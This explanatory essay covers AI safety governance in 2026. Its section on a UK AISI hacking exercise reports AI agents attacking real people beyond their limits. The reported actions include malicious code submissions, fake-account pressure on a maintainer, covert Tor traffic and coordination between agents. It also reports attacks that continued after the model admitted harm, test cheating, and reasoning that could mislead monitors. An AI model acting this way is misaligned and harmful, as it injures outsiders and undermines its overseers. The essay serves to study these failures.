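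Companies grant this access voluntarily, so the institute has a reason to avoid offending them. In its early years, it named few of the models it tested. The business magazine Raconteur counted two detailed evaluations of named models, while the institute had reported anonymous results for 22. More recently it has been blunter, reporting in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI helps to pay for the institute's grants, so this report is fairly good evidence that the money has not stopped the institute from publishing unfavorable results, though readers can't know what it chose not to publish.

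The institute also has no power to keep a model off the market. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained that its pre-release work did not stop the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. A minister had pointed to laws that apply once people use a chatbot, and to some voluntary requirements. Dodds's example is weak evidence of the quality of the institute's research, because the institute could not have blocked Grok even with a perfect test.

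### Grants and company credits

Besides testing models, UK AISI funds outside researchers. In February 2026, it announced the first 60 projects under its Alignment Project, a fund that had reached £27 million (UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). About a fifth of that, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. In 2025, UK AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and advice from its own researchers. A separate Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI.

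The grants address the problem that rivals can use a company's safety findings for free. A government can pay a university for research that every developer will use, including slow theoretical work of the kind that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from. The sums are modest for a field whose experiments need a lot of computing power, so the computing power included in a grant may matter as much as the money.

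The October budget package also created an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, to help detect outbreaks and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit. The government is contributing £100 million. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support from Anthropic.

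The companies' contributions therefore make up two-thirds of the announced £300 million, but credits are worth less than cash. If running a model costs its developer 40% of the list price, £100 million of credits costs the developer only £40 million. The lab also can't spend credits on salaries or equipment, and scientists who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch. This dependence is less worrying than it would be at the institute, because the lab will mostly use AI rather than evaluate it. But the government is now accepting large gifts from companies whose models it tests.

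### The attack during a British test

In July 2026, the institute's own testing put outsiders at risk during a hacking exercise in which an AI agent had to find protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 runs the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

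In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

The unauthorized actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 21% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would attack if each run started fresh.

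Several of the institute's own choices made the attack possible:

- It gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools.
- It switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do at their most capable.
- It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits.
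- No monitoring system watched the runs as they happened.

The faulty instructions do not fully explain the attacks, because agents also attacked in some runs where they had everything they needed. Like many testers, the institute allowed open internet access. It admits that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorized action, it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but in both cases the agent ignores what its operators intended.

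Companies made similar mistakes that month. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own hacking tests on 30 July, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes. The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. In this respect, a state laboratory under little commercial pressure was no more careful than the companies, though it disclosed its mistake quickly.

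### Asking the model whether the attack would do harm

The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known these people were real.

During a long task, an AI agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, using another program to simulate the internet so that the model couldn't harm anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would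 hurt a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and not allowed, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The model often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think it could make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

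Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked after stating, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. When models can recognize simulated tests, any laboratory, government or private, can learn less from them.

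The investigation made good use of the institute's access to competing companies' models. Its researchers could read the models' full reasoning and run the same experiment on all of them, which a company could do only if its rivals agreed. But the institute had helped to cause the accident it was investigating, so it had a reason to emphasize the model's faults, just as Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the test's. The two published separate analyses on the same day, and Anthropic did not put all the blame on the set-up, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". METR, the nonprofit that also looked into OpenAI's accident, is to review the transcripts independently.

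### China's approval system

China has no single body like the British institute. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, think tanks and state-backed laboratories launched in early 2025. The network coordinates existing organisations and represents China in international discussions, but has no large testing staff of its own.

However, the Chinese state, unlike the British and American institutes, can require companies to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public. It has done so since August 2023. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and its model must answer at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 acceptably.

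The first category of risk on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The government's power to block a product makes companies test it, but they test for whatever the government fears most. A question bank like this would also probably not have revealed what Mythos 5 did, because the attack came from a long series of actions rather than one bad answer.

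### When secrecy is reasonable

A testing body has good reasons to keep some things private. If it publishes its questions, developers may train models on them, and a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone else design one. But it can usually still publish the result and the general method. The British institute's incident report was useful even without sensitive details, so the need to protect test material does not justify the American centre's complete silence.

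In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank payments secure, and reported them to the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, had asked both companies to pause this research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

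The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The case for delay is that replacing a cryptographic method can take years, because it is built into phones, bank systems and satellites. If an attack becomes public before the repair is ready, criminals and foreign governments can use it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure. But in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country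 or a few companies.

The NSA is also not a neutral judge of how long to keep a weakness secret, because it may want to use the weakness against foreign targets before anyone repairs it. There is a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard found a powerful method of attack. They strengthened the standard against it but, at the NSA's request, did not publish the method, which left users of other systems exposed. Academic researchers rediscovered it in the late 1980s and used it to break other ciphers, including a Japanese one whose designers had not known to guard against it.

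Here the companies want to continue the research and a government agency wants it to slow down, which is the reverse of what people usually expect in a race. The companies' motives are mixed too, because finding such weaknesses makes systems safer in the long run but also advertises their models.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the administration also created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy.

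In November, the government still had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. On 3 December, the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

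The companies will therefore choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An auditor that wants to keep a client also has a reason to be lenient, much as the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator felt pressure from their employer. A well-funded federal testing centre could check the auditors' work. The present centre, with $10 million a year and no permanent director, would struggle to do this for six of the world's richest companies.

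### State disclosure and audit laws

Three American states have gone further and made some duties compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main provisions.

| Law | In force from | What large AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
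| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. For the smallest company covered, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Few companies would want the publicity, but one that was about to lose an important launch to a rival might pay the fine anyway.

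The reporting rules address a gap. Until California's law took effect, an American developer could usually keep a dangerous failure secret, as TEPCO did for 29 years after control rods slipped out of position at Fukushima Daiichi. California keeps the incident reports confidential and plans to publish only an anonymous yearly summary. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it does for the nuclear industry's institute, but rival developers won't learn much from the summary unless it describes what went wrong in some detail.

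A duty to disclose also needs enforcement, as poor compliance with the law on posting drug trial results showed. State officials will need enough technical staff to recognize a misleading safety framework, and they will compete for those people with the companies they oversee.

None of the three laws sets a minimum for safety research. A developer could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. The Illinois audits might lead developers to do somewhat more research if auditors ask for evidence that a safeguard works and developers have to run new experiments to provide it.
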